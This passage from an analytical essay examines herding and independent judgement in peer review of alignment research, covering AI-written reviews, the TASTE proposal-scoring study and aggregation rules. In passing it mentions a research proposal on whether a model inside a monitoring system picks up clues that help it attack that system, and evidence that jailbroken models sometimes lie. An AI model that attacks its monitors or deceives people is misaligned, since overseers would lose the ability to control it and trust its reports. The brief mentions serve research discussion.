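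Other studies suggest that AI reviewers share further habits. Sharma and colleagues found that the ratings in fully AI-generated reviews were too similar to separate weak papers from strong ones. People who used AI help were much less prone to this, but they were still more lenient towards weak papers than people who worked without it. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared reviews of 300 ICLR 2026 papers and found that reviews by three models more often criticized papers for too few comparisons with existing methods, while human reviews put more emphasis on computing costs.

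Models can also favor famous authors, as human reviewers do. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), telling AI referees that a paper came from a prestigious source raised its score by an average of 0.25 points, and naming a low-prestige source lowered it by 0.72. If a model can tell who wrote an anonymous paper, the authors' reputation could influence, through the model, a reviewer who doesn't know who they are.

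### Whether seeing an AI review changes human scores

None of these trials randomly assigned some of a paper's reviewers to see an AI review before they scored the paper. The ICML trial varied whether reviewers were allowed to use a model, the ICLR trial gave feedback on finished review drafts, and AAAI gave every paper an AI review.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) comes closer. Four people each read the same AI-written critique of one ICLR paper and then rated the paper. The critique contained no score. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only one paper and four raters, even identical ratings would be weak evidence that the critique influenced them.

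NeurIPS designed a larger experiment for 2026. For each paper, it randomly assigns participating reviewers to work without a model, to use one freely through the conference's website, or to use one with structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. The results could show whether assisted reviewers agree more with each other, but they won't directly show the effect of giving a whole panel the same AI review, because each reviewer asks the model her own questions.

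For now, the best indirect evidence comes from the medical grant trials, in which invented scores often led reviewers to change their own. An AI review without a score might have less influence because it gives reviewers no number to move towards, or more because it gives them arguments. Researchers could test this by generating a favourable and a critical AI review of each paper and randomly choosing which one reviewers see. In the meantime, a conference can withhold the AI review until reviewers have submitted their initial scores.

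### Finding errors and supplying opinions

Shared AI advice sometimes helps a panel. Suppose four reviewers use the same model to assess a paper on lie detection, and the model flags that the detector was tested on examples from its training data. If all four confirm this and lower their scores, they agree more than before and their scores are more accurate. If the model had instead described the paper's novelty as limited, and all four had lowered their scores, they would agree just as much without having learned anything they could check.

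In January 2026, ICML ran about 4,500 papers through an AI tool before the submission deadline. It showed the comments to the authors, who could correct mistakes before review, but not to the reviewers.

Even a tool that only looks for errors can lead all the reviewers to miss the same flaw if they stop checking for themselves. Suppose each of four reviewers has an independent 30% chance of finding a flaw in a proof, which gives a 76% chance that at least one of them finds it. A tool that finds 60% of such flaws is twice as good as any one reviewer, but if all four leave the checking to it, the panel's chance drops to 60%. If they also check the proof themselves, the chance rises to 90%.

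Reviewers may be much worse at finding flaws than the example assumes. Dudík and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the organisers had inserted. At that rate, a panel of four reviewers would find such a flaw about 5% of the time, so it would lose little by relying on a decent tool.

That argument applies to proofs, code and data, where a reviewer can confirm the tool's findings, but not to whether a method for supervising today's models would work on far more capable ones. A reviewer can't quickly check a model's answer to that question, and if the other three reviewers have used the same model, their agreement adds little evidence beyond that answer.

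## Evidence from alignment research itself

Most research on herding in peer review comes from other fields or from whole conferences, where alignment papers are a small minority. In *TASTE*, however, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recorded how AI safety researchers scored research proposals alone, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. The team wanted to know whether AI models can tell strong safety proposals from weak ones. This required human judgements to mark the models against, so the team first measured how often experienced researchers agree.

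### How the researchers judged the proposals

The team began with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in AI safety. The team used a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to infer questions that might have motivated these proposals, and added some questions of its own. For each of 45 questions, the model generated 80 new proposals, which the team cut to three with help from automated graders. That left 135 proposals of roughly 250 words each. One proposal was to test whether a model that has operated inside a monitoring system picks up clues, such as delays in the system's responses, that would help it attack the system.

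Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals. They came from MATS, a fellowship that trains people in AI safety research, and Constellation, a research centre. Four of them scored the three proposals for each question. Working alone, each gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher), and rated their own confidence on that question as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each researcher submitted revised scores.

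The two pairs did not discuss the question with each other, so the team could measure held-out agreement, as Hofer and colleagues had done with pairs of doctors. If a researcher scored proposal A above proposal B, the team checked whether the members of the opposing pair had done the same, leaving out anyone who had scored the two equally. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

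### What discussion changed

The table shows how often researchers' preferences matched those of the opposing pair, with the number of preferences in brackets. The post-discussion figures compare both pairs' revised scores.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
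| All | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

Overall, agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after. A four-point drop could easily be chance with this many preferences, so discussion may have done no harm, but there is no sign that it helped on average.

Baig and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, between 53% agreement for all preferences before discussion and 68% for strong-confidence preferences after it. They attribute the 15-point rise to discussion and confidence filtering combined. Filtering alone raises agreement from 53% to 59%. After discussion, agreement rose by the remaining 9 points for strong-confidence preferences, but fell by 10 points for weak-confidence preferences and 7 for medium.

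Discussion may have improved the judgements that researchers felt sure of, but it may also have changed which judgements those were. Suppose a researcher is confident that A is better than B until her partner points out that she misread B. If she lowers her confidence to medium but doesn't change her scores, a poor judgement moves from the strong row of the table to the medium row. Agreement then rises in the strong row and falls in the medium row while the total stays the same, which is roughly the pattern in the table.

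Baig and colleagues took the preferences that researchers had felt sure of before discussion and averaged each researcher's initial scores with their partner's. The averaged scores matched the opposing pair 57% of the time, no better than the original 59%. The team concludes that discussion added information that the solo scores did not contain. The result is evidence against the idea that partners gained only by compromising. But it covers preferences that researchers were sure of before discussion, while the 68% covers those they were sure of afterwards, so a change in confidence could still explain the difference. A better test would follow the same preferences through the discussion, whatever confidence the researchers reported at the end.

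The 68% figure is also uncertain. If the 58 preferences were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 56% to 80%, and the rise from 59% could be due to chance. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58. Another supplied seven, all of which matched the opposing pair, and without those seven the figure drops to 64%. All seven researchers who had strong-confidence preferences to compare after discussion agreed with the opposing pair more on these than on their solo preferences as a whole, but for four of them the comparison rests on four or fewer strong-confidence preferences.

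Even so, the confidence ratings given after discussion look more useful than those given before it. Strong-confidence preferences did only 3 points better than weak ones before discussion, but 22 points better after it. In laboratory experiments, partners' confidence tends to converge, which is a reason for area chairs to rely on the ratings reviewers gave before talking. The TASTE results suggest that this advice could be wrong when discussion reveals who has misunderstood something.

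### Why low agreement does not mean guessing

An agreement rate of 53% makes the researchers look as if they were tossing coins. But suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability p. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so:

probability of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The researchers agree 53% of the time if p is 0.62 and 68% of the time if p is 0.8, so researchers with modest skill can agree only slightly more often than chance. The formula assumes that their mistakes are independent.

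The task was also hard because every proposal came from the same model and had survived the same filters. The overall score was a 2 or a 3 in 72% of reviews. Conference submissions probably differ more in quality, which makes it easier for reviewers to agree about them.

### What the researchers disagreed about

The team recorded the discussions and used another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause, so the percentages are only as reliable as the model's sorting.

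| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
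| Other | 19% |

Misreadings, unfamiliar work and confusing text account for about a third of the disagreements. A colleague can often settle these by pointing to a sentence or a paper, so the revised score is better informed. Different expectations and priorities account for another 44%. The researchers had about twelve minutes to discuss each question, which is rarely enough to settle how future AI systems will behave. When two people who disagree about that leave a discussion with the same score, it is less likely that one persuaded the other.

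One discussion was about jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A researcher with strong confidence preferred proposal A, which was to check directly whether jailbreaks leave traces in a model. She saw this as a simple first step. Her partner, whose confidence was weak, thought it unoriginal and favoured another proposal, citing evidence that jailbroken models sometimes lie. He told her, "if you think A is nicer, I respect that," but kept his own choice slightly ahead. She gave both proposals a 3 but still nominally ranked hers first.

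She may have learned something from the research he cited, or she may have been returning his courtesy. The agreement figures are based on the overall scores and exclude ties, so her preference wasn't counted once it became a tie. The figures therefore can't show how often partners softened their views for each other's sake.

### How filtering produced the 77% figure

To test AI models on comparisons with a fairly clear answer, the team kept a preference only if a researcher held it with strong confidence after discussion and that researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points. For proposals that answered the same question, requiring the two-point gap raised agreement from 68% to 83% but left only 18 preferences.

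The team therefore added pairs of proposals written for different questions. Often nobody outside the original researcher's pair had scored both proposals, so the team drew a score for each proposal at random from the people who had not discussed it with that researcher, and checked which score was higher. By this measure, requiring a two-point gap raised agreement from 64% to 79%.

The larger gap went with higher agreement only when researchers were confident and had talked to someone. With weak or medium confidence after discussion, agreement stayed between 45% and 56%. For proposals on the same question, strong-confidence preferences with a two-point gap matched the opposing pair 46% of the time before discussion and 83% after. This is the best evidence in the study that discussion removes bad mistakes, since a researcher who has misread a proposal may well be confident and far off. But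 it compares only 26 preferences with 18, and it is the most striking of many comparisons the team could have made.

A few proposals dominated the 166 pairs that passed these filters, with one appearing in 40. After limiting each proposal to ten appearances, the team had 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Held-out scores agreed with the original researcher on 77% of the 85 pairs that did not end in a tie. If the team had chosen at random which surplus pairs to drop, this figure could have ranged from 70% to 82%. For the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

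The 77% is an estimate of how often researchers agree on cases selected because agreement was likely. After discussion, researchers expressed 353 preferences between proposals on the same question, and only 19 (about 5%) passed both filters, but a conference also has to decide cases like the other 95%. Two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 answers, so the benchmark partly measures whether other people share those two researchers' taste.

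Baig and colleagues think the estimate is slightly too low, because drawing the two scores from different people adds noise from how each person uses the scale. But it may instead be too high. The team calculated the final figure from the same data it used to check that its filters raised agreement. It also left out another 24 questions, produced slightly differently and scored by four of the ten researchers, which it judged to be of lower quality because agreement was much lower.

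Of the AI models, Claude Fable 5 did best, matching 60% of the researchers' answers. The others did about as well as chance, even Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

### From short proposals to full papers

The researchers had about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four more to discuss it. Conference reviewers usually spend much longer on a paper, and more time might have prevented some of the misreadings. The researchers also sometimes scored proposals outside their speciality.

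The proposals had no experiments to rerun or proofs to check, so the researchers were judging whether each idea was important, new and feasible. Reviewers of an alignment paper have to make similar judgements about its significance, and these are the ones they find hardest to verify. TASTE is therefore more informative about disputes over whether a paper matters than about disputes over whether its experiment is sound.

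The study also lacked some of the pressures of a conference, since it had no area chair, no author defending the work and no decision to reach. But partners spoke to each other directly, so they may have felt more social pressure than anonymous reviewers do.

Nobody has carried out the 135 proposals to see which lead to useful research, so the study measures agreement, not accuracy. The instructions may even have encouraged agreement, because researchers had to give preferences "that an experienced AI alignment researcher in that domain would agree with", which rewards guessing the common view. A researcher who saw unusual promise in an unfashionable idea had some reason to score it lower.

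### A small pool of experts with shared training

The study's participants illustrate how small and connected the field is. All ten came from two organisations. The instructions told them to score proposals as if they were mentors in Anthropic's fellowship, and pointed anyone unfamiliar with that kind of research to Anthropic's alignment blog. The proposals derived from ideas by researchers at three organisations. If four such reviewers assessed a paper, they would give separate initial scores, but they might have learned what good research looks like from the same people.

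Training programmes can spread a common standard through selection and teaching. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that many of the programme's empirical research streams for the summer 2026 cohort used a test of research taste, in which applicants evaluated an invented research direction. About 394 of roughly 600 applicants at that stage took it. If mentors favour applicants who do well on such a test, they select people who already share the testers' idea of a promising direction. But MATS also puts each cohort at about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so the fellows learn from many different people, which should preserve some variety.

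Funders could have a similar effect. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of AI safety work, has supported both MATS and Redwood Research. Researchers who depend on the same funder have a reason to work on the problems it considers important, and may come to share its view. The funder and the researchers may also have reached the same view independently, so a shared funder alone is weak evidence of influence.

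A small pool also makes a second opinion less informative. If only a dozen people can judge work on some narrow question, a paper that one conference rejects may go to the same reviewers at the next. A second rejection then adds little evidence about the paper, even if nobody looks up the earlier reviews.

In TASTE, alignment researchers with similar training and identical instructions agreed barely more often than chance when they scored proposals alone. Their similar backgrounds evidently did not give them the same taste in individual ideas.

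The ten researchers could still share assumptions that the study could not detect. Every proposal was for empirical research, and most were meant to suit a short fellowship. If all ten overrated experiments on current models compared with theoretical work, every proposal would have benefited and the preferences between them would have looked the same. A follow-up study could test for this by adding theoretical proposals and having qualified people from outside these programmes score the set too. If the two groups disagreed with each other much more than people within each group did, shared training would be a plausible reason.

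### The argument over deference

People in and around AI safety have long debated, largely on internet forums, how much to defer to each other. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) makes a strong case for deferring. Lewis argues that on most questions people should give very little weight to the view they personally find most convincing, and should follow something close to the expert consensus. He reasons that someone who disagrees with equally capable and well-informed people usually has no good grounds for thinking that the others are mistaken.

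Deference risks an information cascade, in which everyone reports the consensus as their own view and later readers count the same few opinions many times. To avoid this, Lewis argued that people should distinguish what they would believe on their own assessment from what they believe after taking everyone else's views into account. They can then act on the second and still tell others the first. A conference reviewer can already record both by giving her own assessment in the initial score and letting her colleagues influence the final one.

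Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, took the opposite side in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He argued that experts sometimes work under incentives that keep them from correcting a mistake, and that an outsider can learn to recognise such cases. Many alignment researchers think similarly about mainstream machine learning, which in the past paid little attention to the risks that motivate them. The same argument also applies to the consensus within their own field.

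In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022), Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models, wrote that he thought newcomers felt too much pressure to work out their own views on everything. He thought it was often fine to defer to others, for example when choosing what to work on, but that having their own views helps people do good research.

Much of this dispute depends on whether the experts reached their views independently or adopted them from each other. A newcomer often can't tell, because people seldom say where their opinions came from. Reviewers could help by writing "I checked this" or "I am relying on the other reviewer here". These essays offer arguments but no data on how often alignment researchers defer in practice.

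### What conference experiments leave open

The trials of discussion order at ICML 2020, duplicate committees at NeurIPS 2021 and reviewer anonymity at UAI 2022 covered papers on many subjects, and none reported separate results for alignment papers.

Such results would have been hard to interpret because the sample would have been small. Suppose 26 of the 882 papers in the NeurIPS experiment (3%) had been about alignment, and the two committees had disagreed on six of them. The disagreement rate would have been 23%, the same as for the whole conference, but the 95% confidence interval would have run from about 9% to 44%. Decisions on alignment papers could therefore have been much more or much less arbitrary than decisions on the rest.

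An easier first step would be to use ICLR's public records to compare several years of alignment papers with other papers that had similar initial scores. If alignment reviewers converged more, even when the authors had supplied no new evidence, that would be a reason to suspect more herding. It wouldn't prove herding, because conceptual objections may depend more on argument and less on new experiments. A randomised trial that pooled alignment papers from several conferences would give a clearer answer.

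## Review procedures and decision rules that protect independent judgement

A conference can protect independent judgement by controlling what reviewers see and when, or by choosing a decision rule that gives less weight to late changes of mind. Some of these measures are easy to adopt and already partly in use. The evidence for them is uneven, and much of it comes from forecasting rather than peer review.

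### Separating, recording and anonymising judgements

Hiding the other reviews until a reviewer has submitted her own prevents her from herding towards them when she first scores the paper. ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR already do this for reviewers who meet the deadline. ICLR could cover latecomers by holding back a paper's reviews until all of them are in, although the paper's authors would have less time to reply. NeurIPS could show the area chair's first meta-review to authors straight away but to reviewers only after they have responded to the rebuttal. The best support for such rules comes from the medical grant trials, in which reviewers who saw invented scores changed their own almost half the time. Hiding reviews does not stop reviewers from deferring to a famous author's name or to an AI tool they all consulted before writing.

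Keeping the initial scores on record lets the area chair see what reviewers thought before they could conform. The Finnish grant study by Fogelholm and colleagues suggests that these scores are worth keeping. Two panels assessed each of 65 proposals. On each panel, two reviewers scored the proposal from 1 to 6, and the panel then discussed it and agreed on a joint score. According to Boudreau, the two panels' joint scores differed by at least two points for 26% of the proposals. When the researchers instead averaged each panel's initial scores, only 14% had gaps that large.

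That comparison favours averaging, because averages tend to fall in the middle of the scale, where large gaps are rarer. On a measure that corrects for chance agreement, both methods scored 0.23. The panels agreed on whether a proposal deserved funding in 69.2% of cases using averages and 64.6% using joint scores, a difference of three proposals. The meetings therefore added no measurable reliability to the scores reviewers had already given, although averaging was not clearly better either.

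Recording initial scores takes almost no effort. The main risk is that reviewers may defend their first scores harder if they know those scores will stay visible. The trial with the frozen figure found no sign of anchoring, but its participants had no colleagues watching them.

Hiding reviewers' names from each other is meant to reduce deference to rank, and the UAI 2022 trial supports the practice. However, it also prevents reviewers from seeing who has relevant expertise. Reviewers could instead state what they have checked, which is more useful than a job title. Marcoci, Vercammen and colleagues (2022), in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, point out that venues could still reveal the names at the end, which would discourage careless or abusive reviews.

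### Delphi and the value of reasons

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi technique in the 1950s to collect experts' forecasts without the social pressures of a meeting. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, list its four features: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical average at the end.

In the classical version, the experts first suggest which issues matter, and the organiser turns these into a questionnaire. Each expert answers it privately. The organiser then sends everyone the median answer and the range containing the middle half of the answers. Experts outside that range may have to explain their answers, still anonymously. Everyone answers again, and the rounds continue until the answers stop changing much, usually after two or three. The group's answer is the mean or median of the last round. The experts don't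 have to agree, and Rowe and Wright warn against adding rounds to force a consensus when experts have good reasons to differ.

Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in one. They were more accurate than the average answer of people who never interacted in 12 comparisons, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. These counts don't show how large the differences were, and in many of the studies students answered questions such as what the diameter of Jupiter is. Expertise may matter, because in one study panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own field and less accurate on others.

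The type of feedback also matters. In an experiment published in 1996, Rowe and Wright had some people answer again with no feedback, showed others the group's averages, and showed a third set the other members' reasons without any averages. The people who saw reasons improved the most. They changed their answers less often than the others, but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth.

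This supports showing reviewers each other's arguments before each other's scores. A conference could release the text of the reviews a few days before the scores, though this would add those days to the schedule. Reviewers could often guess a score from the text, so the separation would be imperfect.

A conference could also have each reviewer write her reasons before she enters her score, so that she doesn't pick a number on impulse and then look for arguments to defend it. This only requires reordering the form, but the evidence for it is weaker. Boudreau's survey of field experiments found that prompts and checklists for reviewers rarely improve anything. In trials across several journals, for example, asking reviewers to check that a paper reported basic facts about its methods made no meaningful difference to the published articles.

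### The IDEA protocol and the repliCATS project

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a descendant of Delphi that lets experts talk to each other. As Hemming and Burgman (2018) describe it in *Who to Trust?*, an organiser recruits a varied group and gives it questions with numerical answers. Each expert investigates a question alone and privately gives a best estimate with a lower and an upper bound. The experts then see how their estimates compare and discuss the differences with a facilitator, who encourages them to question each other's evidence and clear up different readings of the question. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these mathematically.

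A reviewer might score a conference paper as "best estimate 5, lowest 3, highest 7". The area chair could then distinguish four unsure reviewers from four confident reviewers who disagree with each other.

The repliCATS project at the University of Melbourne used IDEA to predict whether findings in the social and behavioural sciences would replicate, meaning that a new study would find a statistically significant result in the same direction. These predictions can be checked against the results of replication studies, a kind of check that peer review normally lacks.

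In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023), Wintle, Smith and colleagues tested 25 people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology. Participants worked in five groups of five to assess 25 claims that other teams had already tried to replicate. For each claim, they spent about 15 minutes reading and estimating alone. They then saw each other's anonymous estimates and reasons, and talked face to face for about another 15 minutes before estimating again.

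The average estimate of the 25 participants was on the right side of 50% for 21 of the 25 claims. After discussion, 254 individual estimates improved, 121 got worse and 250 stayed the same. Twenty participants became more accurate overall. No control group made a second estimate without discussion, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking again.

The 84% is also probably too high as a guide to other claims. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023) caution in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* that the replication results were already public and some participants may have known them. Later tests used claims whose outcomes nobody knew yet.

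| Test | Claims with a known outcome | Correct before discussion | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology workshop, 2019 | 25 | Not given | 84% |
| COVID-19 preprints, experienced groups | 29 | 69% | 64% |
| COVID-19 preprints, beginner groups | 29 | 59% | 66% |
| Published social science papers | 37 | Not given | 68% |

*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports the COVID-19 figures. Discussion helped the beginners and slightly hurt the experienced groups, though with so few claims neither change means much. Nineteen of the 29 claims replicated, so always predicting success would have been right 66% of the time, as often as either set of groups. The average of a simple survey, whose respondents did not deliberate in groups, was right 72% of the time, and a forecast based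 only on the original study's p-value was right 76%.

The largest project had somewhat better results. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (2026), repliCATS had a median accuracy of 68%, with a range of 59–78%, and prediction markets, in which people trade bets on the outcome, reached 73%. With both methods, about 76% of the time, a claim that replicated had received a higher forecast than one that failed, so the groups clearly had some skill. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports success rates of 76% and 78%, but these use each project's best-performing metric, which makes a method look better than it is likely to be in future use.

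So structured groups can judge research better than chance, but these tests don't show that such groups do better than simpler ways of combining independent opinions. Participants also answered a narrower question than peer reviewers do. Reviewers of an alignment paper could answer a similar question, such as whether a lie detector would stay above 80% accurate on a different model. IDEA has no comparable record of judging whether a paper matters.

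Marcoci, Vercammen and colleagues nevertheless propose running journal review this way, and acknowledge that its benefits there are untested. IDEA groups usually have four to seven experts, so panels would not have to grow much. But discussing each of ICML's 24,000 papers for fifteen minutes, with four reviewers present, would take 24,000 hours of reviewers' time and another 6,000 hours of facilitators' time. A conference could limit the discussions to disputed papers. It should also be cautious about using the area chair as facilitator, because reviewers may defer to the person who recommends the decision.

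### Sending a sample to a second committee

A second committee judges a paper without being influenced by the first committee's discussion. The NeurIPS consistency experiments showed that it is feasible to send a random sample of papers to two separate committees, and that doing so reveals problems that measuring agreement within each committee would miss.

Duplicating submissions also takes less work than it sounds. Duplicating 1% of ICML's submissions would mean 240 papers and about 960 extra reviews, spread over 17,000 reviewers. If the committees disagreed on about 23% of them, as at NeurIPS in 2021, the organisers could estimate the conference's disagreement rate to within about five percentage points. Duplicating 240 alignment papers would give an equally precise estimate for alignment research.

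A random sample helps the organisers evaluate the process but does little for the other 99% of authors. A conference could instead send the papers that split the first committee to a second one. Those papers would get a fresh opinion, but the schedule would be longer and reviewers in narrow fields would be harder to find.

### Means, medians, advocates and lotteries

The simplest decision rule is to average the initial scores. Discussion can't influence the result, and if reviewers' errors are independent, the mean makes good use of every score. But one careless or dishonest score can shift the mean a long way. Such a score usually has much less effect on the median, but the median is less precise. With four reviewers whose errors follow a bell curve, its error variance is about 19% higher than that of the mean.

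Neither rule corrects for reviewers who are generally harsh or lenient. *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews* (Tan, Bei and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that adjusts for several kinds of miscalibration. On synthetic data, it selected better papers than ranking by average score did, but this doesn't show how well it would work on real reviewers who handle only five or six papers each.

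Taking the mean or median of reviewers' scores disadvantages a paper that one reviewer thinks is excellent and the rest find ordinary. An advocate rule lets a single strong supporter get such a paper accepted. Some research funders do this with "golden tickets", each of which lets a reviewer secure funding for one proposal whatever the others think. The rule protects a lone supporter from pressure to conform, because she doesn't need to win a majority. It suits new areas of alignment research, where only one member of the panel may understand what a paper offers.

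Giving reviewers tickets to champion papers would also let in more bad papers that a reviewer was too enthusiastic about. If each of four reviewers has an independent 5% chance of championing a bad paper, the chance that at least one does is 19%. Reviewers could also champion their friends' work. Tickets therefore have to be scarce. If each of ICML's 17,000 reviewers had one, there would be far more tickets than the roughly 6,500 papers it accepts. Giving one to every twentieth reviewer would limit the number to 850. There is little direct evidence on whether championed papers turn out better than the ones they displace.

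A lottery among borderline papers is meant to limit the effect of small and accidental influences near the cut-off. Reviewers first separate clear acceptances from clear rejections, and the organisers draw at random from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has funded some exploratory projects this way since 2013. Within the borderline group, persuading a colleague to raise a score from 4 to 5 doesn't improve a paper's chances, although lobbying can still move a paper into or out of the group.

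A lottery discards the information in papers' scores, so it should include only papers with nearly equal scores. Suppose papers' mean scores have a standard deviation of one point, and the means from two committees have a correlation of 0.58, close to the NeurIPS 2021 figure. If the committees' errors are independent, and both quality and errors follow a bell curve, a paper that scores half a point more than another is the better one about 66% of the time. With a gap of a tenth of a point, this falls to 53%, close to the 50% expected from drawing lots. A lottery among papers within a tenth of a point of each other therefore loses almost no information, but widening the range to a full point would discard useful judgements.

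### The surprisingly popular answer

All of these rules work poorly when most reviewers share a mistake. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a method by which an informed minority's answer can prevail. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

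For example, the researchers asked students whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but only about a third of the students answered no, according to RetailWire. On average, the students predicted that 23% would answer no. "No" was surprisingly popular, so the method picks it even though most students answered yes. It works here because students who know the capital is Harrisburg also realise that many others will get it wrong, while those who get it wrong expect nearly everyone to agree with them.

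Suppose ten reviewers vote on whether a method for supervising today's models will work on far more capable ones. Six say yes and predict that 90% of reviewers will say yes. Four say no, but they know the popular view and predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70%, or 82%. Only 60% said yes, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

MIT News reported that the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than confidence-weighted voting in tests on state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* suggests also using the method for panel decisions about scientific merit.

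The researchers could look up the right answers in their tests, but nobody can look up whether the supervision method will work, so a wrong result would go undetected. A misguided minority can produce the same pattern as an informed one. Suppose 5 people in 100 hold a false belief and know it is rare, so they predict that 5% will share it. The other 95 hardly know the belief exists and predict 1%. The average prediction is 1.2% and the actual share is 5%, so the false belief wins. The theory rules this out only if everyone reasons correctly from the same background knowledge. That assumption is doubtful for alignment researchers, who disagree about the foundations of their field.

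Lu and Kong (2023) note in *Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior* that the method needs many voters and a question with an objective answer, but a paper has only a few reviewers, and their opinions can legitimately differ. They adapted the method for small panels by redefining a paper's quality as the share of reviewers who would accept it if they all had full expertise and made a full effort. Their score compares the actual share of accept votes with the share implied by the reviewers' predictions, then adjusts for how noisy the votes are.

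Suppose paper X gets two accept votes out of three. Its supporters put the chance that another reviewer would accept it at 80%, and its critic puts it at 60%. The expected share of accept votes consistent with both predictions is 75%, since 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% = 75%. The actual share is 67%, so X did worse than expected. Paper Y gets one accept vote out of three, but its supporter predicts 40% and its critics predict 20%, which implies an expected share of 25%. The actual share is 33%, so Y did better than expected and ranks above X.

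The correction is appropriate if reviewers expected X to do well only because of its long proof or famous authors. If they expected it because X really is the better paper, the correction penalises X for its merits. Lu and Kong's model excludes that possibility by assuming that both papers' quality is drawn from the same distribution and that reviewers' predictions account for any bias, but a reviewer who doesn't realise that long proofs impress people can't predict the effect. Lu and Kong calculated that the score makes fewer ranking errors than the average rating, but this result depends on both assumptions. For alignment papers, an area chair could reasonably use a surprisingly popular minority view as a reason to ask questions, but not to decide whether to accept a paper.

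### Authors' rankings of their own papers

The isotonic mechanism, which the statistician Weijie Su proposed in 2021, uses information from outside the review panel. Authors who submit several papers to a conference rank them from best to worst. The mechanism then adjusts the review scores to fit that ranking, keeping the sum of the squared changes as small as possible.

Suppose an author ranks paper A first, B second and C third, and their mean review scores are 6, 4 and 5. A has the highest score, so it keeps its 6. B and C are in the wrong order, so each gets the average of their two scores, 4.5. If the scores had matched the ranking, none of them would have changed.

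Authors know their papers well, but they also want them accepted. Su proved that an author does best by ranking her papers honestly if, among other conditions, each additional point is worth more to her than the last. That condition can fail when a conference accepts every paper that scores at or above a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 4 and an author expects her papers to score 5 and 3. If she ranks them honestly, the scores stand and only one paper is accepted. If she reverses the ranking, both papers get a 4 and are accepted.

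*The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) tested whether authors' rankings of their own papers could improve review scores at a conference with 6,538 submissions from 18,535 authors. Right after the deadline, the team asked everyone with at least two papers to rank them, and received 1,342 rankings covering 2,592 submissions. Scores adjusted using these rankings were better than the raw ones at estimating a paper's expected review score. The team suggested cautious uses, such as helping senior area chairs spot questionable recommendations.

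This is good evidence that authors know something reviewers miss. But the experiment measured success against what reviewers would say on average, so an error that most reviewers share would count as correct. The mechanism also leaves the total of an author's scores unchanged, so if reviewers add half a point to every paper from a famous laboratory, reordering the papers won't remove that bonus.

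Using authors' rankings of their own papers may also favour people who are already well placed. *Rejoinder* (2026), a reply to commentaries on the experiment, discusses the concern that authors with many papers gain most, because a longer ranking contains more information. These authors tend to be productive senior researchers, while a newcomer with a single alignment paper has nothing to rank.

### One paper under different rules

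Suppose four reviewers score a paper on a scale of 1 to 10. Their scores are 8, 4, 4 and 3 at first, and 5, 4, 4 and 4 after discussion. The conference normally accepts papers with a mean score of at least 5. Its advocate rule would accept any paper that at least one reviewer scored 8 or higher, and its lottery would include papers with means of at least 4.5 but below 5. For the isotonic mechanism, suppose the paper's author also submitted a second paper, which has a mean of 5.25, and ranks it below the first.

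| Rule | With initial scores | With revised scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of at least 5 | 4.75, reject | 4.25, reject |
| Median of at least 5 | 4, reject | 4, reject |
| One score of 8 or more | Accept | Reject |
| Lottery for means from 4.5 up to 5 | Enters the lottery | Reject |
| Isotonic mechanism, then a mean of at least 5 | 5.0, accept | 4.75, reject |

The surprisingly popular method can't be used here, because the reviewers made no predictions about each other.

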